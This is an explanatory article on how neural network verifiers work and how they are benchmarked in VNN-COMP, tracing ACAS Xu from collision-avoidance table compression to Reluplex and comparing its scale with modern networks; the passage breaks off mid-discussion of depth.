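# How representative are the benchmarks for neural network verifiers? ACAS Xu, VNN-COMP and the scale of modern networks

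## What does a neural network verifier do, and how are verifiers compared?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing checks only a sample of inputs, so the network could still fail on the others. A verifier analyzes the whole set at once, so it interests people who want to use networks in aircraft, cars or power grids.

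Researchers compare verifiers by running them on shared collections of problems. Since 2020, the main venue has been VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held each summer alongside a conference on computer-aided verification. Its best-known problems come from ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, far fewer than modern networks typically have. Whether success on these small networks carries over to larger ones depends first on what a verifier computes and what the competition counts as success.

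### Instances, properties and verdicts

A network computes a function f, which turns a list of numbers x (pixel values, say, or sensor readings) into another list of numbers f(x). Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, define the verification problem by adding a bounded set X of inputs and a condition P on the output. The verifier has to show that

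for every x in X, the condition P(f(x)) holds.

X is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input value. The effective input dimension is the number of input values that may vary within the box, and it can be far smaller than the network's total number of inputs. For example, the image classifier VGGNet-16 takes 150,528 input values, but some of the problems on it let only one pixel change.

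The most common property is local robustness: a classifier's answer should stay the same for all small changes to one given input. A classifier produces one score per class and answers with the class that scores highest. Take an image a with the correct class c, and let ε be the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. Local robustness at a then means

for every x with |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for all i: f_c(x) ≥ f_j(x) for every class j.

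A typical ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The property is local because it covers only inputs close to one image, so a proof for that image does not apply to the next one. Other properties cover a wider range of inputs. Some require that a larger input never produce a smaller output, and some must hold in every state a control system can reach.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) uses "instance" to mean one network with one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, and a suite is a collection of benchmarks. For each instance, a verifier can return "verified", meaning that no input in X breaks the property, or "falsified", meaning that some input does. It can also give up or run out of time. The files and result tables use "UNSAT" for verified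 and "SAT" for falsified because the property file describes a counterexample, and the verifier decides whether one exists.

A verifier is sound if it never calls a property proved when it is false, and complete if it settles every instance given enough time. On the VNN-COMP website, the organisers distinguish exact methods, which are sound and complete, from over-approximating methods, which are sound but incomplete. An over-approximating method computes a set that contains all the true outputs and some extra ones. If the whole set satisfies the property, so do the true outputs. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive. Completeness doesn't limit how long a verifier may take. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running times in the worst case, and a complete verifier with a two-minute limit can still leave instances unsettled.

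A falsified verdict is easier for an outsider to check than a verified one. It comes with a counterexample, and running the network once on that input shows whether the output breaks the property. A verified verdict is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so running the network on any number of them won't confirm it. Confirming it would take a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, name such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so for now accepting a verified verdict largely means trusting the tool.

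Even a counterexample may not hold on every machine. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verifiers often treat a network as a function on real numbers, whereas computers execute it in rounded floating-point arithmetic. Wu (2025), one of the competition's organisers, told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* about inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

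### A proof by hand

Bunel and colleagues give a toy problem small enough to work through on paper. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. It has two hidden neurons with the ReLU activation function, max(0, z), which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

y = −a − b

The property to prove is y > −5.

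The simplest approach is to push intervals through the network, which is a basic form of bound propagation. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so a lies between 0 and 4. b has the same range. The output y = −a − b therefore lies between −8 and 0. This bound is correct but too loose for the proof, because −8 is below −5.

Yet the property is true. The neurons a and b can never both be large, because a is active only when x₁ + x₂ is positive and b only when it is negative. Interval arithmetic misses this because it keeps a separate range for each neuron. The problem arises because both neurons are unstable, meaning their inputs can be positive or negative within X. If the input of a were positive throughout X, a would equal x₁ + x₂, and the verifier could treat it as an ordinary sum.

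The verifier therefore splits on a. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then a equals x₁ + x₂, which is at most 4. The input of b is then zero or negative, so b = 0 and y ≥ −4. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then a is zero and b is at most 4, so again y ≥ −4. The two cases cover every input, and −4 is greater than −5, so the property holds.

If the task had been to prove that y > −3, the verifier should have looked for a counterexample instead, such as x₁ = x₂ = 2, which gives y = −4.

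A verifier can also split on the inputs. Splitting the range of x₁ at zero and computing intervals for each half improves the bound only to −6, because in either half one neuron can still reach 4 and the other 2. Splitting x₂ at zero as well gives four boxes. Where both inputs are positive, b is zero and a is at most 4; where both are negative, a is zero and b is at most 4. In the two mixed boxes, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so neither neuron exceeds 2. All four boxes therefore give y ≥ −4, which completes the proof, but with four cases instead of two.

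Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Suppose the input z of an unstable ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The ReLU's output then never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −4, u = 4 and s = x₁ + x₂, this gives a ≤ s/2 + 2 and b ≤ −s/2 + 2. Adding these bounds cancels s, so a + b ≤ 4 and therefore y ≥ −4, without any split. Linear bounds succeed here because they are written in terms of the inputs, so they keep the relationship between a and b that the interval bounds lose.

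The lines also leave some slack. At s = 0, the line allows a to be 2 when its true value is 0. This does no harm in this toy example, but in a deeper network the verifier has to account for the slack in the next layer, which makes the lines there looser. The error grows from layer to layer until the final bound is too loose to prove anything, and the verifier has to split again.

### Branch and bound

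Most of the leading verifiers automate this combination of bounding and splitting, which is called branch and bound. Bunel and colleagues showed in 2017 that several earlier methods, which came from logic solving and looked quite different, were special cases of it. Their version starts by adding a layer to the network so that the property holds when the new output is always positive. In the toy example this output is y + 5, so the question is whether its minimum over X is above zero.

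The verifier keeps a list of open cases, at first just X. It picks a case, splits it, and computes a lower limit on the output for each part. A part with a positive lower limit cannot contain a counterexample, so the verifier drops it. The verifier also tries concrete inputs from each part, and if one gives a negative output, that input is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, the remaining parts go back on the list. When the list is empty, the property is verified.

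How long this takes depends largely on what the verifier splits. Halving the range of each of n inputs once produces 2ⁿ boxes, which is 4 for the toy example and 32 for a network with five inputs. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and no computer can go through 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Splitting on ReLUs produces at most 2ᵏ cases for k unstable neurons. Once the verifier has fixed every neuron as active or inactive, the network is linear on the remaining part of X and a linear programming solver can settle the case exactly, which makes the method complete for ReLU networks. Stable neurons need no splitting, so two networks of the same size can take vastly different amounts of time to verify.

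Bunel and colleagues tested what makes an instance hard by varying a small network, with 10 inputs and four layers of 25 neurons, in one respect at a time. Running times were longer when the network had more inputs or wider layers, or when its output only narrowly satisfied the property. The trends were similar for all the solvers they tried, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the instance rather than the method.

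Tighter bounds generally take longer to compute. In the same paper's tests on collision-avoidance networks, the best new method spent about 1.8 seconds on each case, while an older solver called Planet spent 1.5 milliseconds. The slower method still did better overall because its tighter bounds left it far fewer cases to examine.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) reduces the time spent on each case. It builds on CROWN, a method that propagates linear bounds through a network and runs efficiently on graphics processors. The toy example shows CROWN's weakness. After the split on a, the proof used the fact x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 to conclude that b is zero. A program that recomputes b from the original box ignores this fact, so it allows b to reach 4 again and its bound returns to −8. Earlier verifiers passed such split constraints to a linear programming solver, which is slow. β-CROWN instead builds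 them into the bounds through adjustable parameters (the β in its name), which it tunes to make the bounds as tight as possible. On robustness benchmarks, this was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

### The tools

Eight verifiers appear often in the results. Some of them pass shapes more general than boxes through the network, such as zonotopes, which are centrally symmetric and have flat faces, and star sets, which in the form these tools use are more general still and are described by linear constraints. The descriptions below are based on those the teams gave to Kaulen and colleagues. The description of Marabou, which did not enter in 2025 or 2026, is based on Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

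| Tool | Home | Method |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, with partners | Linear bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors; winner in 2021 and in each year from 2024 to 2026 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | Bounds combined with clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that records failed combinations of splits so as not to repeat them |
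| PyRAT | CEA-List, France | Zonotopes; splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | Zonotopes in large batches on graphics processors; splits inputs and neurons together |
| nnenum | Stony Brook University | Star sets with several levels of approximation, for ReLU networks |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | Star sets, exact or approximate; also has a mode with only probabilistic guarantees |
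| SobolBox | Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar | Samples inputs and searches for counterexamples |
| Marabou | Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Stanford University, with a partner | Constraint solving, with the cases divided among parallel processes |

Unlike the other verifiers, SobolBox can answer "unsat" simply because its search finds no violation. Its author describes that answer as high-confidence but unsound, so it is not a proof in the sense above. SobolBox is still useful for finding violations.

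### The rules of VNN-COMP

Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition every network came as a file in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks, and every property as a file in VNN-LIB, a small language for constraints on inputs and outputs. The VNN-LIB file for the toy network would state that both inputs lie between −2 and 2 and that the output y is at most −5. A verifier that proves that these constraints cannot all be met has proved that y > −5 over that input range.

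The organisers ran all the tools themselves on rented Amazon cloud machines. Each team chose from three machine types of equal cost: one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and two with fewer processors and a graphics card each. Each benchmark's proposer set the time limit for each instance, and the limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours, enough for six one-hour instances or a hundred of 3.6 minutes. Teams fixed their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public, but they already knew the benchmarks and could tune for them.

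A correct verdict earned 10 points, whether verified or falsified. A wrong one cost 150. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" counted as zero. For each tool t and benchmark B, the organisers computed

points(t, B) = 10 × correct verdicts − 150 × wrong verdicts

score(t, B) = 100 × points(t, B) / highest points of any tool on B

and the sum of the scores over all benchmarks in a track decided the ranking. One wrong verdict thus wipes out fifteen correct ones, which gives teams a strong reason to answer "unknown" when in doubt.

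Dividing by the best result gives every benchmark the same weight, however many instances it contains, so a single instance counts for more in a smaller benchmark. In the 2026 suite, if the best tool solves every instance, one instance is worth 8.3 points in a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems (12 instances), about 0.5 in ACAS Xu (186 instances) and less than 0.1 in a sentence-classification benchmark (1,080 instances).

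Tools got no bonus for speed, so one that needed one second scored the same as one that finished just inside the time limit. On saturated benchmarks, where several verifiers solve all or nearly all instances, those verifiers all score close to 100 points and the benchmark no longer distinguishes them.

Scoring requires knowing which verdicts are correct, but for most instances the organisers have no correct verdict known independently of the tools. When tools disagreed, any tool that claimed a violation had to supply a counterexample, which the organisers checked by running the network on that input. If no tool supplied a valid counterexample, the organisers accepted the "verified" verdicts.

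The participants also decided which benchmarks counted towards which ranking. Each tool team had a vote, and a benchmark supported by at least half the teams entered the regular track. Any other benchmark with at least one vote entered the extended track, which had a separate ranking. The organisers introduced this division in 2024. There were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks in 2025, and 24 regular and 6 extended in 2026.

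The 2026 rules are otherwise nearly the same. Ladner and colleagues list the same point values, machines, voting rule and six-hour cap, although the time limits of two benchmarks in their table add up to 11.5 and 15 hours. One change is a new version of VNN-LIB, the language in which properties are written. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so tools accepted slightly different dialects, and it could describe only one network with one input and one output. Version 2.0, by Roy and colleagues, has a precise syntax and meaning, covers properties that involve several networks, and requires whoever writes a property to declare the number format. Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track came in both versions.

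The other change tightened the check on counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted points that met the constraints only within a small tolerance. A point just outside X could therefore count as a counterexample even though the property held everywhere inside X, and two contradictory verdicts could both be accepted as correct. Since 2026, the input has had to lie exactly within X. If the output then breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and counts against any tool that answered "verified". If the output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still receives its 10 points, but the organisers do not count the result against other tools.

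## What is ACAS Xu, and how did it become the standard test?

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and advises its own aircraft (the ownship) whether to turn. It passed a flight test on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014. The system looks up its advice in a very large table, and the networks in the benchmark come from an attempt to shrink that table.

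### From a table to 45 networks

The designers divided possible encounters into a grid of states. They used dynamic programming, an optimisation method that takes later consequences into account, to score five advisories in every state. One advisory, "clear of conflict", means that the ownship need not turn. The other four are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

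The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states where the scores vary smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but the remaining 120 million states, with five scores each, still needed over 2 GB. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain that they wanted a version that would run on older computers because certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. They estimated that anything below 120 MB would be small enough.

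Two years earlier, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) had tried two ways of compressing the table. The first merged nearly identical parts of it, but even the smallest version took up 173 MB. The second trained a single neural network, with seven inputs and about 600,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to reproduce the scores. The network took up only 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size.

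The network's best advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of states. The network still did slightly better than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with a near-collision probability of 1.27 in 10,000 compared with 1.55 in 10,000. The 2016 paper suggests this may be because the network's scores vary continuously, whereas the table's advice jumps from one grid point to the next.

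Speed was a bigger problem, because the network took about 50 times as long as a table lookup and the system may have to handle 30 intruders in the one second between advisories. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen replaced it with 45 small networks, each covering one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Only one of them has to run for any given state, which took slightly less time than the table lookup. The benchmark networks are small because they had to run quickly on old avionics computers.

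The split reduced accuracy somewhat at first. In a new set of 10 million simulated encounters, the 45 networks had a near-collision probability of 1.85 in 10,000, compared with 1.47 for an updated table. After two changes to the training data, the networks' probability fell to 1.45, although they still reversed the direction of their advice somewhat more often than the table did.

### Inside one network

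Each small network has five inputs, because the choice of network fixes the other two of the original seven. The ranges below come from property 7, one of the ten properties described later.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
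| v_own | Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

The five outputs are the scores of the five advisories, and the lowest score wins. Between inputs and outputs are six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, 300 in total. Every neuron receives a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before it, plus a constant called a bias. The parameters are these weights and biases:

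inputs to first hidden layer: 5 × 50 + 50 = 300

between the six hidden layers: 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) = 12,750

last hidden layer to outputs: 50 × 5 + 5 = 255

total: 300 + 12,750 + 255 = 13,305

The 45 networks together have 598,725 parameters, almost the same number as the single network they replaced. At four bytes per parameter, they take up 2.4 MB. The 2018 paper describes a slightly smaller version, with 45 neurons per layer and about 11,000 parameters per network, so its figures don't exactly match the benchmark.

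Papers refer to each network by two indices. The first gives the previous advisory, from 1 (clear of conflict) to 5 (strong right), and the second gives the time until loss of vertical separation, from 1 (zero seconds) to 9 (100 seconds). For example, N₂,₃ is the network for a previous advisory of weak left and a time of five seconds.

### Reluplex

Simulations couldn't prove properties of the networks, so Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a verifier that could. Two of the five researchers, Julian and Kochenderfer, had also worked on the compression.

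Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts from values that satisfy the equations, then corrects any that fall outside their allowed ranges, one at a time. It can't handle a ReLU, which isn't linear. Reluplex therefore represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable and corrects the mismatch later.

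Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The question is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero. Since y is then below its range, Reluplex raises it to 0.5, and raises the output of the first ReLU to 0.5 to keep the equations true. That output doesn't match the ReLU's input, which is still zero, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5. Since this input equals x, x also becomes 0.5. The second ReLU then has an input of −0.5, so its output of zero is correct. Every constraint now holds, and Reluplex has found a solution without splitting into cases.

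If Reluplex has to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits on that ReLU. It also keeps tightening the bounds on all variables, which can show that other ReLUs are stable. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the rest, so Reluplex checked far fewer cases than the theoretical maximum of 2³⁰⁰.

The paper also proves that verification is NP-complete, by encoding a logic problem called 3-SAT in a ReLU network. A 3-SAT problem consists of n clauses, each of which lists three statements and requires at least one of them to be true. The task is to find out whether all the clauses can hold at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes for each clause

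y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

This equals 1 if at least one of the three statements is true, and 0 if none is. These values sum to n exactly when every clause holds. A fast method for deciding whether a network's output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT, for which no fast general method is known. The full proof adds a few more ReLUs to handle inputs between 0 and 1.

Verification tools before Reluplex had handled only very small networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues also tested five general-purpose solvers on eight easy problems from two ACAS Xu networks. Each problem was to determine whether one output could reach a certain value, within four hours. The logic solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and the optimisation program Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each.

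### The ten properties

The harder test was a set of ten properties that describe sensible behaviour for a collision-avoidance system. The table gives Reluplex's results. Each time is the total for all the networks on which Reluplex reached a verdict, converted from seconds.

| | Situation | Requirement | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 verified, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
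| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 verified, 35 falsified | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 | All verified | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower than the ownship | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 | All verified | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left | Advise strong right | 1 | Verified | 5.4 |
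| 6 | Intruder far away | Advise clear of conflict | 1 | Verified | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Advise clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Falsified | 11.1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Advise strong left | 1 | Verified | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Advise clear of conflict | 1 | Verified | 5.5 |

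The verdicts took about ten days of computing in total. Property 4 took an average of five minutes per network, whereas property 6 took two days for a single network. Property 7 allows all five inputs to vary over their full ranges, and Reluplex never finished checking it.

The size of the input set made a similar difference when Katz and colleagues tested local robustness on one of the networks. At one of the points they chose, the proof took six seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01 and four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

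The VNN-COMP version of the benchmark applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and each of the other six to one network, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. The original experiments covered only 171 instances. For property 2, they left out the nine networks whose previous advisory is clear of conflict, and for each of properties 3 and 4, they left out three of those nine.

Property 2 shows what such a requirement looks like in full. It applies when the intruder is more than 17 kilometres away and flying at no more than 66 km/h, while the ownship is flying at over 1,250 km/h. In such a situation, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst of the five advisories. Since a high score is bad, this means

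for every input with ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60:

y_clear < max(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

The two angles can take any value.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) report in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that 34 of the 45 networks violate this requirement for some inputs. All the failures they list are among the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues had tested, so the figure is less informative about the other nine. Marzari and colleagues also estimated the share of the input set that violates the requirement. For N₂,₇ it was between 2.35% and 5.22%, with at least 99% confidence, so the violations in this network are more than a few isolated points.

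The two papers' results differ slightly. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks and proved the property for one. When Marzari and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on five of the networks, it proved the property for two, N₃,₃ and N₄,₂. If both teams checked the same property on the same networks, at least one verdict is wrong. The error could plausibly be in Reluplex's results, because it used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and the Reluplex paper acknowledges that this gave up the guarantee of soundness. But the later paper also contradicts itself, because its full list of failures includes N₃,₃.

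Most of these violations did not matter for the aircraft system. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues say this behavior was later judged acceptable, which means the property was too strict. The counterexample to property 8 was more useful because it confirmed a discrepancy between the network's advice and the table's that had already appeared in simulations. The team planned to retrain the network.

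These results mattered in 2017 because Reluplex could prove facts about networks more than ten times larger than those earlier tools had handled. The networks also came from a real engineering project, and an aviation engineer might care about the properties. Still, the paper calls the networks an early prototype and doesn't show that an aircraft following their advice would avoid a collision. Showing that would require analyzing the networks and the aircraft's motion together.

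### How the benchmark spread

Katz and colleagues put their program and experiments online, so other researchers could run new tools on the same problems and compare their times with Reluplex's, such as the published 50 hours for property 6. As more papers reported results on ACAS Xu, later researchers had more results to compare with their own.

The networks' small size probably helped as well, because a research group doesn't need a cluster to work with 13,305 parameters. Marzari and colleagues used an ordinary desktop computer with a gaming graphics card, on which α,β-CROWN took 74 and 85 seconds for its two proofs of property 2. The architecture is also simple, so a new verifier only has to support ReLUs and fully connected layers, whereas an image classifier may require several other kinds of layer.

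ACAS Xu is also easy to justify as a test case. People outside the field can understand a property such as "turn right if an aircraft is approaching closely from the left" and see why someone would want a proof of it. In 2023, Marzari and colleagues described ACAS Xu as a standard benchmark for verification.

ACAS Xu has not always counted towards the VNN-COMP ranking. The 2022 ranking was based on 12 scored benchmarks that did not include it (Müller, Brix and colleagues, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, 2022), although the nnenum team still listed it among the benchmarks it had entered. ACAS Xu returned to the scored benchmarks in 2023 and stayed there in 2024. In 2025 every benchmark counted in one of the two tracks. Kaulen and colleagues list ACAS Xu among the benchmarks that CORA and nnenum entered, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered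 every benchmark. The 2026 suite again included all 186 ACAS Xu instances.

Engineers are still working on the original storage problem. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes replacing the tables with a graph of yes-or-no decisions, and compares the graph with the tables and with neural networks on the kind of small computers that aircraft carry. Nine years after Reluplex, it still describes ACAS Xu's decision logic as a set of large lookup tables and treats neural networks as one way to compress them.

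## In what ways does ACAS Xu differ from a modern deep network?

Several researchers who build verifiers regard ACAS Xu, or benchmarks like it, as a poor guide to larger networks. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, an extended version of the 2017 paper, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) class ACAS Xu among small networks with few inputs. They argue that a fair evaluation must include convolutional networks, which computer vision relies on. They also found that input-splitting methods do well on small problems but are often inadequate for large networks.

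Others criticise the benchmarks without singling out ACAS Xu. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) reports that one team proposed a new benchmark because many tools could handle only feedforward networks, in which each layer passes its values only to the next. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who developed NeuralSAT, warn in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) that some benchmarks reward shortcuts, such as a quick search for a counterexample or a single bounding pass. Only hard benchmarks test how a verifier handles a huge number of cases. Li and Nguyen complain in the report by Ladner and colleagues that existing instances are often too easy or too hard and that the networks are too similar. Their own benchmark builds harder instances from four existing benchmarks, including ACAS Xu.

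Although ACAS Xu is small by modern standards, it was the deeper of two small benchmarks in the 2019 tests, and Bunel and colleagues used it to see how well verifiers scaled.

### The gap in size

Each ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters. Mistral AI (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, gives about 1.05 trillion for a current open-weight language model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The ratio is

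1,050,000,000,000 / 13,305 ≈ 79 million.

At four bytes per parameter, the ACAS Xu network takes up 53 kilobytes and the language model takes up 4.2 terabytes. The largest graphics card available in VNN-COMP has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the language model's parameters would fill 175 such cards, and the verifier would need more memory to store bounds.

The sentence-classification benchmark in the 2026 suite avoids this problem. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier analyzes only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes 30 of those numbers as input, so its proofs don't cover the language model.

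Size explains less about which verifier wins than the other differences do, because parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty even among the larger networks in VNN-COMP.

### Five inputs or thousands

With five inputs, a verifier can afford to cut up the input set. Suppose it divides the range of every input into ten slices and checks each of the resulting boxes. For an ACAS Xu network and for a classifier of small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, that makes

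5 inputs: 10⁵ = 100,000 boxes

3,072 inputs: 10³⁰⁷² boxes.

At a million boxes per second, the ACAS Xu problem would take a tenth of a second. The image problem would take 10³⁰⁶⁶ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10¹⁸ seconds.

Actual verifiers are less wasteful, because they split only the boxes they can't settle. This doesn't help much on images, because a single split achieves little. If a neuron adds up n inputs with equal weights and equal ranges, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's range by a fraction 1/(2n), which is 10% for five inputs and 0.016% for 3,072. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) similarly explains that the inputs of an image network are so interconnected that a verifier has to split many of them to gain precision.

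Choosing which input to split also takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. BaBSB, the best method on ACAS Xu in the 2019 tests, considers splitting each input, estimates a bound for both halves, and picks the input whose split improves the bounds most. That takes 10 estimates for an ACAS Xu network and 6,144 for the image.

Input splitting adds negligible computation on ACAS Xu and works very well. BaBSB solved 98.4% of 188 problems within an hour each, while Reluplex solved 79.3% within two hours. Bunel and colleagues attribute the gap to better bounds and to the careful choice of which input to split. Splitting inputs was not in itself much better than splitting ReLUs, since two simpler methods, one of each kind, performed about equally well. Both *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided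 Branch-and-Bound* (2022) cite evidence that ReLU splitting is far more effective on large networks. One reason is that a ReLU usually depends on many inputs, so splitting it divides the input set along many dimensions at once.

Leading verifiers therefore use different methods on different benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN developers supply settings for ACAS Xu that turn on input splitting, and MathWorks reproduces these settings. PyRAT also switches between the two kinds of split. A good score on ACAS Xu thus partly reflects input splitting, which is of little use on images.

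Input splitting depends on the effective input dimension, which is the number of inputs that vary. If only a few vary, a verifier can split their ranges even in a large network. For example, VNN-COMP's image generators have up to 68 million parameters but five varying inputs.

### Unstable neurons

A verifier that splits ReLUs is limited instead by the number of combinations of active and inactive neurons. ACAS Xu's 300 ReLUs allow at most 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

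The small number of inputs lowers this ceiling enormously. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space. By a standard result in geometry, 50 such boundaries divide the space into at most

C(50,0) + C(50,1) + C(50,2) + C(50,3) + C(50,4) + C(50,5) = 2,369,936

regions, where C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose k boundaries out of 50. With 3,072 inputs, the same 50 neurons could take on all 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵. Inside each region the first layer is linear, so the same limit applies to the second layer, and so on. The six layers together allow at most about 10³⁸ combinations instead of 10⁹⁰. That is still far too many to list, but a verifier can rule out most of them in large groups.

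More neurons also make each case slower to check. Bunel and colleagues tested two convolutional networks that classify handwritten MNIST digits. Solving one linear program took 0.17 seconds on the network with 1,226 ReLUs and over 2 seconds on the one with 4,804. Within the one-hour limit, a verifier could solve about 21,000 programs on the smaller network but fewer than 1,800 on the larger one.

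This changes which method is best. On ACAS Xu, it is worth computing the tightest possible limits for every neuron, which takes up to two linear programs per unstable neuron in each case. If a tenth of the 4,804 ReLUs were unstable, a single case could require 960 programs and take up to half an hour. For such networks, Bunel and colleagues designed BaBSR, which uses looser limits and chooses where to split quickly by scoring every unstable ReLU in one backward pass through the network. BaBSR may need many more cases, but they found this trade-off often worthwhile. They left it out of the ACAS Xu comparison because its looser limits put it at a disadvantage on small networks.

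The number of unstable neurons is not a complete measure of difficulty either, because some depend on one another. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, construct networks from pairs such as

d = max(0, s + b) − max(0, s + c), with b > c.

Since both ReLUs depend on the same number s, d can never be negative. If s lies between −1 and 1, with b = 0.5 and c = 0, interval arithmetic allows d to fall to −1 because it treats the two ReLUs as unrelated. Linear bounds did well on the toy network in the first section, but here the best pair of straight lines gives only d ≥ −0.25. Over 100 such pairs, the errors add up to 25. A verifier can remove the error by splitting, or by using constraints that cover several neurons at once. On a network with many such pairs, a verifier with these joint constraints may outperform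 a faster one without them.

Researchers who want to test search on this scale sometimes have to create their own instances. For *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), Duong, Xu and colleagues paired each of 38 generated networks with 16 properties. They ran two leading verifiers on each of the 608 combinations for up to 200 seconds and were left with 90 harder problems.

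### Depth

ACAS Xu has six hidden layers, whereas modern networks often have dozens. Approximation errors can grow with every layer, and a small example shows how fast. Let u and v each lie between −1 and 1, and let every layer compute

u′ = (u + v)/√2, v′ = (u − v)/√2.

If all the ReLUs are active, they change nothing, and two of these layers in a row return the original u and v. The true range is therefore still −1 to 1 after any even number of layers. But interval arithmetic widens both computed ranges by a factor of √2 at each layer, so they are 8 times too wide after six layers and 1,024 times after 20.

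Linear bounds avoid this particular error, but they leave slack at every unstable ReLU. If the ReLU's input lies between l and u, the upper line exceeds its output by as much as

u|l| / (u − l).

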